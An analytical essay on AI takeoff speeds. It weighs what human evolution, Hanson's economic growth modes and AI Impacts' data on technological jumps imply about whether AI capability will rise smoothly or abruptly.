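Yudkowsky relies on what seems to be stronger evidence, that no other living species equals humans in intelligence. He argues that if each advance in intelligence had been harder than the last, other species should have had time to catch up with the leader. Chimpanzees, for example, should have reached simple language while our ancestors were still developing complex grammar. He contrasts intelligence with poison, which millions of species have without any one of them dominating the rest.

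But a species with better poison doesn't take over the planet, whereas one with technology may. Suppose new species of human-level intelligence evolve even as often as once every million years on average, and the first one needs 100,000 years to occupy the planet and shut out the rest. In about 90 percent of cases, no second species will evolve in that time. If such species practically never evolve, the figure is 100 percent. The likelihood ratio between these two extremes is only 1.1. Shulman and Bostrom note that if the first intelligent species couldn't make technology, it might not pre-empt the others. But most of the clever animals we know can handle tools, with whales and dolphins as possible exceptions.

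Our species also had near-equals on Earth until recently. *Children of time* describes Neanderthals who used fire, made tools from several parts and wore ornaments, and reports that brains grew in parallel among early humans on different continents. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that they inherited most of their intelligence from ancestors they shared with us, so they didn't catch up from far behind. Still, a biologist 50,000 years ago would have found a much smaller gap between our species and the next most intelligent one. Pre-emption removes the survivor's near-equals, which makes its lead look like a bigger jump than it was.

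### Features that could have been different

Being an observer does not guarantee having a brain like an ape's. We could have found that ours was a hundred times larger than our relatives', or that it contained a large organ that theirs lacked. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the human brain has no special "engineering" module. Apart from some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, it is mainly larger. On the smooth hypothesis, a gain in ability as great as ours should probably have required a bigger change to the brain, so the similarity favours the abrupt hypothesis.

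The strength of this evidence depends on what else we count. Evolution builds complicated organs slowly because many mutations are useful only after others have become common. If mutation C needs both A and B, it can't spread until they have. Yudkowsky himself says that a few hundred thousand generations allow only limited novelty of this kind, however strong the selection. Because human intelligence evolved in so short a time, our brains were likely to resemble those of apes on either hypothesis. Treating the short time and the small change as separate pieces of evidence therefore counts much of the same evidence twice.

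The lack of half-developed technology in other lineages is informative too. Humans may have shut out present-day rivals, but they can't have stopped dinosaurs from making stone axes. If an earlier lineage had developed science, its members might be here in our place, but one that got no further than stone axes or fire need not have prevented us from evolving. We might expect some lineages to have stopped at these middle levels if the path is smooth, whereas almost none should have if it is abrupt. Crows make hooked tools and some monkeys use stones, but no lineage apart from ours is known to have mastered fire.

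Two facts weaken this evidence. First, other lineages have had little time. According to the review, sociality, tool use and high intelligence evolved in at least eight of them, all within about the last 100 million years. Even the troodontids, the dinosaurs with the largest brains for their size, were only about level with ostriches and chickens. Second, our own ancestors occupied the middle levels, and ones with much smaller brains than ours made stone tools for more than two million years.

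The table uses invented ratios to show how much selection can matter. Each ratio is how many times more probable a feature is under the abrupt hypothesis than under the smooth one.

| Feature | Ratio if someone had picked Earth at random | Ratio for a species that asks about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation is very young | 3 | 1 |
| No earlier civilisation | 2 | 1 |
| No living equal | 5 | 1.1 |
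| Small change to the brain | 2 | 2 |
| No half-developed technology in other lineages | 3 | 1.5 |
| All five together | 180 | 3.3 |

Someone who starts at even odds and ignores selection ends up more than 99 percent sure that the path is abrupt. After correcting for selection, she is 77 percent sure. Even the corrected ratio of 3.3 may be too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the features are independent given either hypothesis, which is doubtful. Selection accounts for most of the apparent evidence, but the last two features still provide some evidence for an abrupt path.

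### How the measure changes the verdict

These ratios concern what a species can do, but the evidence looks different for brain size. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossil skulls, allowing for body size and uncertainty about dates and relationships between species. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in more recent species.

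Other researchers think brain size increased more in steps. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes an 80 percent jump in brain size about 1.9 million years ago, on top of a gradual trend. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds growth from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and again from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change in between.

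Even the shorter of Gingerich's two growth phases lasted 500,000 years, or about 20,000 generations. He sorts the fossils into intervals of 100,000 years because their dates are no more precise than that, so a "jump" in the record may have taken thousands of generations. The typical change from one generation to the next was about the same as biologists measure in living animals. We could have found that our brains appeared in a single leap, so the fact that we didn't is evidence against a sudden change in the brain. There could still have been a sudden change in what brains could achieve.

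Brain size is a poor guide to achievement. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of an ape's. But it made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

We can also measure the rise by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, as AI Impacts does for technologies. *Children of time* reproduces a line fitted to the largest brain relative to body size in each period over the past 500 million years. The line doubles about every 51 million years and reaches 2.6 today, on a scale where an average mammal scores 1. Humans score about 7, which puts them some 75 million years ahead of the trend. That is a large discontinuity, but dolphins score 4 to 5 and so were already 33 to 50 million years ahead. Some of their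 relatives' brains grew faster over the last 10 million years than hominid brains did. None of these animals developed technology, so whatever made humans different was not simply a record rate of brain growth.

A count of genetic changes would make the human line look even less special. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate mutations since the two lines split, and we couldn't tell from the totals which species had built cities.

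Technological output, by contrast, hardly rose for most of our species' 300,000 years, then shot up within the last few thousand. But according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, brains were largest before this rise, in the late Old Stone Age, at an average of about 1,500 millilitres, and have shrunk since. We therefore can't use the steepest part of the technological curve to measure how much ability a larger brain adds. Much of the rise must reflect the knowledge that people built up and shared. AI Impacts accordingly describes the argument from hominids as one about a jump in returns, "if not in intelligence itself", and doubts that superior individual intelligence explains human success.

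A gradual cause can have a sudden effect. The *If Anyone Builds It* page compares the human brain to a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if each leads to slightly more than one, so a small change in the pile can make the reaction run away. In an earlier essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggested that our ancestors went through something similar under steady selection, when one easy improvement happened to lead to another. He added that this was an observation "with a sample size of one".

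Both accounts are consistent with the brain changing slowly while technology advanced rapidly. So is Paul Christiano's explanation, discussed in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that evolution was hardly selecting for technological ability until late. If he is right, the jump in output may reflect a change in what evolution selected for, and a process that optimized for technological ability from the start might have produced no jump.

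## Whether evolution's aims explain the jump from apes to humans

Evolution has no literal aims, but at any given time natural selection favors some abilities over others. The jump in technology from apes to humans is therefore a single observation with two competing explanations. Capability may be inherently prone to jumps, so that even a process that always selected for useful intelligence would make little progress for a long time and then leap. Or capability may grow smoothly under such selection, and technology leapt only because natural selection had favored other things before it happened to produce the abilities that technology needs. AI developers deliberately select for useful intelligence, so they should worry about a similar jump if the first explanation is right, but have less reason to if the second is, unless they are neglecting something comparable.

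Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the case for inherent jumps. Scott Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. He also offers a comparison he calls forced. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the 7 million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

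### Changing selection pressures

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defends the other explanation. Ngo later named his argument the *changing selection pressures* argument. It has four premises:

1. Chimpanzee evolution did not mainly select for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture.
2. A process can leave large, easy gains untouched in abilities that it doesn't select for, so a few simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at these things.
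3. As a species and its surroundings change, natural selection can quickly start to reward an ability it had ignored, and that ability then improves fast.
4. AI developers select for usefulness the whole time, so they will take easy gains in usefulness as they come up.

If the first three premises are true, we should expect a leap like ours even if returns are smooth. Christiano concludes from the fourth, which is about AI, that AI's usefulness is much more likely to grow steadily.

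Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection might not have favoured technology all along, even though technology made humans extremely successful. Natural selection can't favour skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, and someone who passes knowledge on to the next generation gains very little, even if the group gains a lot.

Alexander compares this to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. For years it designs better and better products and sells almost none of them. Then the chief executive notices the oversight, and sales jump from near zero to millions of units overnight. Such a jump could happen only at a company whose management had been strangely indifferent to profit, even though the company seems to have acquired a vast new capability.

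Some evidence for the opening premise doesn't depend on the human case. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman cites claims that the correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, about 0.4 in simpler jobs, and about 0.2 in repetitive manual work. He presumes it is lower still for animals that have no hands or that graze, and tries out a figure of 0.1 for orcas and elephants. If reproductive success works like success at a job, and everything else is equal, natural selection would raise intelligence about one-sixth as fast at a correlation of 0.1 as at 0.6. The analogy is loose, and chimpanzees do have hands, but it gives a reason to think that intelligence is only a small advantage to most animals in their circumstances.

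### How the story limits the update

Christiano adds that the prior probability of his story "upper bounds the possible update about the nature of intelligence." He doesn't derive this bound, but it follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines.

Let *s* be the probability that his story about evolution is true, given that returns are smooth. This has to be the probability before anyone looks at the human leap. Suppose also that the story, if true, is certain to produce such a leap. The leap could have other causes too, so if returns are smooth, its probability is at least *s*. If capability is inherently prone to jumps, its probability is at most 1. Therefore:

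likelihood ratio for inherent jumps ≤ 1/*s*

If *p* is the prior probability of inherent jumps, the posterior probability is at most:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*)

The more plausible the story was in advance, the weaker the evidence the leap can provide. If *s* is 0.3, the leap can multiply someone's odds by at most 3.3, which would raise a starting probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, to about 27 percent. If *s* is 0.05, it can multiply the odds by up to 20, which would raise the same starting probability to about 69 percent.

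| Prior probability of the story (*s*) | Highest likelihood ratio | Highest posterior from a 10% prior | Highest posterior from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 27% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 69% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 92% | 99% |

The true figures may well be lower than these upper limits. If inherent jumps would produce a record like ours only 60 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio at an *s* of 0.3 is at most 2, which raises a prior probability of 10 percent to at most 18 percent.

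The ceiling rises if the story doesn't guarantee a leap, since evolution might neglect technological ability for ages and then improve it slowly. If the story had only an even chance of producing what we see, we should halve *s*. With a 10 percent prior and an initial *s* of 0.3, this raises the ceiling from 27 to 43 percent. Christiano's remark is therefore correct as long as "the story" includes the claim that the neglected ability would improve abruptly once it began to matter.

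### Whether the story is too convenient

In 2021 Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage, and the two then argued about it directly. In response to the Bayesian remark, Yudkowsky says that theories that explain away the few data points against a view often don't have high prior probabilities, and that people who base their picture of the future on such theories drift into "more comfortable private fantasy worlds" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

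Someone who makes this reply accepts the limit but disputes the value of *s*. The reply can succeed only if *s* is quite small. If someone initially gives inherent jumps a 10 percent probability, the leap can raise that probability above 50 percent only if *s* is below 1/9, or about 0.11.

Whether *s* is that small depends mainly on the second of the story's two claims. Hardly anyone doubts the first, that evolution wasn't selecting for science. Yudkowsky himself says that humans "just wandered into" general intelligence, so that claim isn't a convenient excuse. The second claim, that a few changes were enough to produce a huge, sudden gain in technological ability even with smooth returns, is doubtful. Suppose someone gives the first claim a probability of 95 percent and the second, given the first, 30 percent. Then *s* is 0.285 and the ceiling is 28 percent. If she gives the second only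 10 percent, *s* is 0.095 and the ceiling is 54 percent.

Hindsight makes this part hard to judge. Christiano knew about the human leap when he thought of his explanation, and anyone who now estimates how probable it was beforehand knows about the leap too. Other species offer an independent check. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo looks for other cases in which evolution missed an important improvement and then made it suddenly. He mentions invasive species and runaway sexual selection, in which mates' preferences drive a trait to extremes, but thinks both are better described as changes in what counts as success than as sudden gains in fitness. They are therefore poor examples of evolutionary oversights, but they suggest that abrupt change is fairly ordinary after a shift in selection, which is some support for a higher *s*.

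Yudkowsky also objects that the essay treats smooth progress as the default, shows that each argument against it might fail, and then returns to the default. He imagines an essay that instead assumes fast takeoff and finds flaws in every argument for a slow one. In terms of the limit, this is an objection to *p* rather than *s*, and it is the stronger of the two objections. Someone who starts at 50 percent can reach 77 percent even with an *s* of 0.3. Christiano's low starting point rests largely on how rarely other technologies have made sudden jumps, so it can't be better than that comparison.

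Yudkowsky would also like more than a reason why evolution might differ from AI development. He says Christiano offers no estimate of returns like the one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, neither a curve for evolution nor an account of how it would change when engineers do the investing. Yudkowsky asks himself whether this demand for rigour is unfair, and in part it is. Christiano can defend his claim that the leap is weak evidence about the curve without knowing the curve's shape. But he does need to know more to predict that AI progress will be smooth.

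### A small change that opened many domains

Yudkowsky's other main reply is that some small change in design opens many domains at once, whatever evolution was rewarding at the time. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them. A chimpanzee consists of genes that did well at chimpanzee tasks, but humans went on to master nuclear physics, metallurgy and many other subjects that none of their ancestors had needed. He concludes that there must be a way to add a modest number of genes to something like a chimpanzee and get an animal that can learn all of these.

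Christiano says that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution didn't optimise them to be useful, while Yudkowsky says it is because their intelligence isn't general. To build a nuclear plant, an animal would have to solve problems in many unfamiliar fields, and natural selection could never have trained it for each one separately. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, and they happened to be general enough to solve those problems too.

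The limit doesn't apply to this reply, because saying that a small change can open many domains is different from saying that capability is inherently prone to jumps. Christiano's own story includes simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at technology. Both explanations therefore imply that a small change had a very large effect, and someone can be nearly certain that one did whatever value she gives to *s*. Because both explanations imply this, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and it can't help her choose between them.

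To conclude from this that AI will jump suddenly, Yudkowsky must also assume that developers will find such a change late, when they can exploit it at once. Christiano thinks they will find it early, because if generality is very useful, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it. It will then first appear in weak systems and improve from there. Evolution, by contrast, did not favor generality until it helped animals reproduce.

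Yudkowsky agrees that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are optimising for generality, and he finds it very plausible that the first general AI will be less sophisticated than the brains of the apes that became human. But he thinks even a weakly general system could then become powerful very quickly. Developers might put 100 times more computing power into it as soon as they see an exciting result. It might also have abilities that early hominids lacked, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic.

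This seems right but incomplete, and the human record adds little support because no hominid could enlarge its brain a hundredfold in a few months. To settle the point, we would need to know how AI systems behave after a small change in design, especially whether they improve in many unrelated fields at once and how useful the versions just before the change already were.

Yudkowsky also concedes that the path from handaxes to nuclear plants needed "some added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware." If much of what separates us from apes is knowledge that people built up later, the genetic change may have done less than his argument supposes. It may have given us access to one domain, learning from other people, which then let us learn the others.

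### Whether simple changes would have been enough

Ngo's assessment of Christiano's argument focuses on this kind of learning. He divides human intelligence into general cognitive skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees are fairly good at all of these except the cultural skills. He gives a 50 percent probability that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture.

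Christiano's argument depends on evolution's aims explaining the jump from apes to humans. If a few changes would have been enough for culture, evolution went a long time without making an easy improvement, and a process that selected for culture would have found it sooner and progressed more steadily. But if culture was only possible once other abilities were almost human, even a process that selected for it would have made little progress for a long time and then a great deal.

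Ngo considers three explanations for the lack of advanced culture in other animals, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about jumps |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Inherent jumps |
| It would be useful, but selection doesn't directly reward it | 45% | Evolution's neglect |
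| It is too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | Inherent jumps |

To support the explanation from usefulness, he cites experiments by Lewis and Laland, which suggest that culture becomes far more valuable as animals copy each other more accurately. If a skill passes from one animal to the next until one fails to copy it, and each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time, the skill reaches 10 animals on average, counting the inventor. At 95 percent it reaches 20, and at 99 percent it reaches 100. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful, with no change in what evolution selected for. Larger social groups might have a similar effect.

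The explanation from neglect is the one that fits Christiano's story. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners may be deceived or may not return the favour. But animals face the same difficulties with other kinds of cooperation and often overcome them, for instance by cooperating with relatives first. Chimpanzees sometimes behave altruistically, so Ngo finds it odd that they didn't also develop an early form of culture if it would have helped them even more. He still gives this explanation the highest probability because he can imagine a few thousand years of selective breeding giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

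Nobody will run that experiment, but faster-breeding animals could provide a partial test. Christiano's view would be favoured if selection for imitation and teaching quickly produced traditions that grow from one generation to the next. Inherent jumps would be favoured if the animals made no progress until breeders had also improved their memory and reasoning. The complexity of language is harder to test, because nobody knows how much of human infants' remarkable ability to learn it depends on mental skills that evolved for other purposes.

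Ngo's probabilities can't be used as values of *s*, because he chose them with the jump from apes to humans in mind. They are estimates that already take the evidence into account.

### Whether AI developers would miss them too

Even if evolution missed something simple, the argument applies to AI only if developers do better than evolution did. Ngo asks whether people will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AI systems, and puts the probability at only 30 percent. If Christiano's argument needs a yes to both questions, and the two are independent, it has a 15 percent chance (0.5 × 0.3) of working. Ngo's own conclusion is not as strong. He says the questions are very hard to pin down, calls the argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and reports only a small shift towards very fast takeoff.

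Ngo has doubts about developers partly because AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. He also suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could benefit chimpanzees enormously. We know that it worked for humans, but we still understand rather little about why.

He adds that people don't design modern AI systems in much detail. They choose a training method and a goal, and an automatic optimiser does the rest. This could lead to jumps in several ways. Developers may overlook an important idea because they don't understand what the optimiser is producing. If new ideas become more valuable as computing power grows, a late discovery will have a bigger effect than an early one. And developers may be unable to specify the abilities they want, so they train on whatever is easy to measure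 and hope that other skills follow. They would then not be optimising directly for what they care about, much as evolution didn't optimise for technology.

This last possibility is the most serious for Christiano, because it means that developers can intend to build useful systems without selecting for usefulness. But Ngo's question sets too high a standard. Christiano only needs developers to pursue very large improvements before long, not every simple improvement all the time. A field that overlooks an idea for a year may still progress fairly smoothly. Ngo himself gives another reason to expect smooth progress. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so a system with serious gaps can still be valuable, whereas an animal has to manage by itself. So the 15 percent estimate of Christiano's chance of being right is probably too low.

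To decide this, one would need to know how often in the history of AI a simple idea that had been available for years suddenly produced a large gain, and whether the gain was in something developers had already been trying hard to improve.

### The start of cultural transmission

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, draws a stronger conclusion than Christiano does. He argues that we know why the human leap happened, and that the cause can't recur in AI. His essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* sets out his argument and disputes it.

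In Pope's account, animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die. He supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes only one adjustment. Culture let humans keep some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope estimates that culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Brains could have improved smoothly throughout, and the leap came when their learning began to accumulate.

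AI developers have no comparable untapped resource, because they already put most of their computing power into training large models and don't throw away a billion steps of learning for every step they keep. Pope concludes that evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI. He thinks takeoff could be fast for other reasons, such as AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects these to cause smaller jumps than culture did.

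The *Response* objects that if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely have become more confident that AI will be gradual too. If the absence of a leap would have been evidence against sudden progress, the leap must be evidence for it.

The logic is sound, and an example with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence might be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that capability is inherently prone to jumps. She gives a leap like ours a 90 percent chance of happening if it is and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. A gradual record would have lowered her probability to about 2 percent, so the leap has to raise it, but only to about 17 percent. Pope is therefore wrong that evolution provides no evidence, though he could be right that it provides very little, as the limit implies for anyone who thinks his explanation was likely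 from the start.

He might answer that once culture began, the leap was bound to follow, whether or not intelligence is prone to jumps. He would then have to explain how culture began, which is the weakest part of his account. Many animals learn by imitating their parents but don't build a civilisation, so being able to pass on some learning can't be enough. Something else about humans must have made their learning accumulate.

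A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how a small improvement in copying knowledge might explain the jump. Suppose each generation copies some of the knowledge it inherits and adds discoveries equal to 8 percent of that inheritance. If it copies 90 percent, total knowledge shrinks by 2 percent per generation. If it copies 95 percent, knowledge grows by 3 percent per generation and doubles in under 600 years. Knowledge grows only when more than 92 percent is copied, so an animal just below that threshold would have some culture but no prospect of a civilisation.

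The threshold seems to support Yudkowsky, who also uses the comparison with a pile of uranium in the 2021 exchange. But growth is still slow just after a species crosses it. If people copy 92.1 percent of what they inherit, knowledge grows by only 0.1 percent per generation and takes about 17,000 years to double. Christiano similarly argues that cultural evolution should have overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, not when culture was already far ahead. Yudkowsky asks in reply when in hominid history they were ever equally fast. Nobody can say exactly, but the two million years in which hominids made stone tools look more like a slow start than a sudden one.

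How abrupt the change is therefore depends on how quickly something moves past the threshold. Evolution could improve copying only over many generations. AI developers might move much faster, for example by giving a system far more computing power, and then even smooth returns would offer little protection. The *Response* adds that AI systems doing AI research would resemble humans working out how to teach other humans, which is the process Pope credits with the leap.

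Pope's account would gain support if archaeologists found that technology began to accumulate when copying and teaching improved, while what one person could work out alone changed little. Evidence that earlier hominids or other apes already commonly copied well, with little effect for a million years, would weaken it.

### Success by evolution's own measure

AI Impacts questions whether there was a leap in anything that evolution was selecting for, which it describes as the short-term ability to prosper, physically and socially. Humans are far ahead of earlier hominids in engineering, but it isn't clear that they were unusually far ahead in this ability. Alexander notes that *Homo erectus* spread across most of the Old World without mathematics. One test would be to compare how numerous and widespread the various hominids were before farming. Steady growth from one species to the next would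 suggest that the traits under selection improved smoothly and that only other traits improved abruptly. A sudden rise with *Homo sapiens*, well before farming, would count against Christiano's argument.

By the same argument, if evolution had selected for human-like success from the beginning, it should have been able to produce animals with chimpanzee-sized brains whose abilities were recognisably human, only somewhat worse. *Homo floresiensis*, with its ape-sized brain and sophisticated tools, comes close to this description, but it is imperfect evidence because its lineage had probably been under selection for toolmaking for a long time.

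AI Impacts lists questions whose answers could make the argument for jumps compelling. It asks how much of humans' success comes from individual intelligence, which it doubts is the main cause, and how much comes from sharing innovations. It also asks which mental abilities separate individual humans from apes, and whether evolution might have been selecting for those abilities indirectly. Tests comparing apes with very young children would help, because the children have not yet absorbed much culture. Christiano's explanation would be hard to defend if the children were far ahead in memory and reasoning and evolution had plausibly been rewarding those abilities in apes too. If the children were far ahead only in imitation and language, his explanation and Pope's would both be more plausible.

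The last question on the group's list is how strongly brain size affects important skills. If making an ape's brain three or four times larger were enough to give it a physicist's abilities, developers might expect similar leaps from larger computers. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time their systems approached human level. A jump would then occur only if the opportunity to benefit from more hardware appeared suddenly, for example because someone had just discovered an algorithm that could use it.

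## Which past transitions count as similar

AI Impacts finds the argument from apes and humans weak, partly because the group starts from the history of technology, where large jumps are rare, and has found no convincing argument that AI is likely to be an exception. Someone who starts from the rise of humans, which was a large jump, would instead need a reason to expect that AI won't bring another.

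Each of these starting points is a *reference class of events*, a set of past events similar enough to a coming one to supply a base rate. (This differs from the reference class of observers in SSA.) An event belongs to many such classes, and their base rates may differ. Advanced AI, for example, is a technology, a possible source of economic growth and perhaps a new kind of mind. A commenter called taw on the forum LessWrong put it in another class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that such beliefs had a success rate of zero. The difficulty of choosing among the classes is called the *reference class problem*.

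### Origins of minds and of life

Origins of general intelligence are the past transitions most similar in kind to AI, but we know of only one, the human case. One case can't show how much such origins vary, so nobody can tell whether it was typical. If AI repeated it, takeoff would be fast, taking about a year by Scott Alexander's rough comparison. Yudkowsky relies on the human case more than almost anyone, but he reasons about how brains and natural selection work rather than treating it as a base rate.

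*Major evolutionary transitions* are a somewhat larger class. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published the best-known list in 1995, with eight transitions from the first populations of replicating molecules to human societies with language. Other lists are shorter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled four transitions, and Mills and colleagues examined five. The class is little help in estimating how quickly transitions happen, because they are hundreds of millions of years apart and the record is usually too coarse to show how long each one took.

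Yudkowsky comes closest to using this class. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he says that if he had to put self-improving AI in a class, the other two members would be the divide between life and non-life and the divide between human design and evolution. He doesn't derive a takeoff time from them. He concludes that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too cautious.

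In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection made up mostly of their 2008 blog posts, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks the origin of life was a break from earlier trends. Before life, nothing built on earlier successes. A star that burned for longer, for example, didn't make the next star any more like it. Suppose that the first molecule able to copy itself had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of forming by chance. If it then made 10 billion copies, the probability of coming across one rose to 10⁻²⁰. More importantly, some copies contained errors, and a few of those errors made better copiers, whose own errors could lead to further improvements. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could have foreseen this by extending earlier trends, though someone who modelled the molecules in enough detail might have.

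Hanson accepted this account of the past. But Yudkowsky defines the class of similar transitions as huge changes in how optimisation works. This excludes processes that looked equally promising but turned out to matter much less, so the class can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's own class consists of changes in the growth rate of the world economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. For most of that time people lived near subsistence, so these are largely estimates of population. He describes history as a series of "modes", in each of which output doubles at a steady pace. To join an old mode, with output *x*, to a new one, with output *y*, he uses the formula:

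total output = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, the two outputs simply add up. A larger *a* makes the switch to the faster mode more abrupt, and an *a* near zero makes it more gradual. The best fit is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, since the two competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, since those two helped each other. Hanson also includes the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, because an economy of human-like creatures wasn't possible until brains reached human size.

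| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Next doubling time if the same speed-up happens again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 140 times | 2.3 weeks |

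The late date for industry reflects how gradual that change was. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which he attributed to the economy still being halfway between the two modes.

The apparent precision of the last column, which Hanson notes, depends on how he counts transitions. His alternative model, a sum of four exponential curves, fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It splits the industrial era into two modes with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, which adds two much smaller speed-ups, of about 15 and 4 times, to the list. The next doubling time could then be anything from 0.05 to 4 years. Counting the Industrial Revolution as two changes instead of one therefore moves the slow end of the forecast from about two weeks to four years.

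Hanson checked his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The model he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth, although its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. This check only tests forecasts within a growth mode. To test a forecast of a new mode, we can imagine a forecaster in 1700 who knew only the first two speed-ups in the table. She would have predicted that output would soon double every 3.7 to 6 years. That range is close to Hanson's fitted figure of 6.3 years and within a factor of about four of the 15 years he observed. This is impressive for a change of this size, but less so because Hanson already knew how the series continued when he chose brain growth as the earliest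 mode.

The early data are also sparse. For everything before 10,000 BC, Hanson relies on two population estimates, and in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". A contributor to the discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that elaborate statistics on such data add much to verbal debate. More recent figures are better, and they don't show continual acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth over the last half-century has been far below the long-term trend. This is compatible with Hanson's model, in which growth is steady between transitions.

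*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* notes that each past transition took less time than the economy had needed to double once in the previous growth mode. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Based on past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, he expected output eventually to double every week to a month, though dividing his 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. He thought the most likely cause would be machines that can do most human mental work.

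This would be an extremely fast takeoff, but no single machine would leave everyone else behind. Hanson pointed out that the gains from farming and industry were spread among competitors much more evenly than those from the origin of life, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. In the 2008 debate, he gave less than a 1 percent chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10 percent.

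### Jumps in the history of technology

Technologies in general are by far the largest class. AI Impacts collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, looked for measures with enough historical data, and applied its years-of-progress method to each measure. Its researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the jump unmistakable.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. As of its last update in March 2021, it had found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were of at least a century. Only 63 events caused these 88 jumps, since one invention can affect several trends. Ten of the events caused robust jumps of more than a century, and 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) contained at least one such jump.

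*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten, which include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives from roughly half that of TNT to twice that, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

The base rate depends on whether jumps are counted per year or as a share of progress. A trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, or 2 percent over 20 years. But because such jumps are big, they accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in these trends. The annual rate is the better starting point for forecasting whether AI will jump next year, and the 14 percent figure is better for forecasting whether AI will cross a particular level, such as the human level,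 in the middle of a jump. Grace wrote that jumps turned out to be more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

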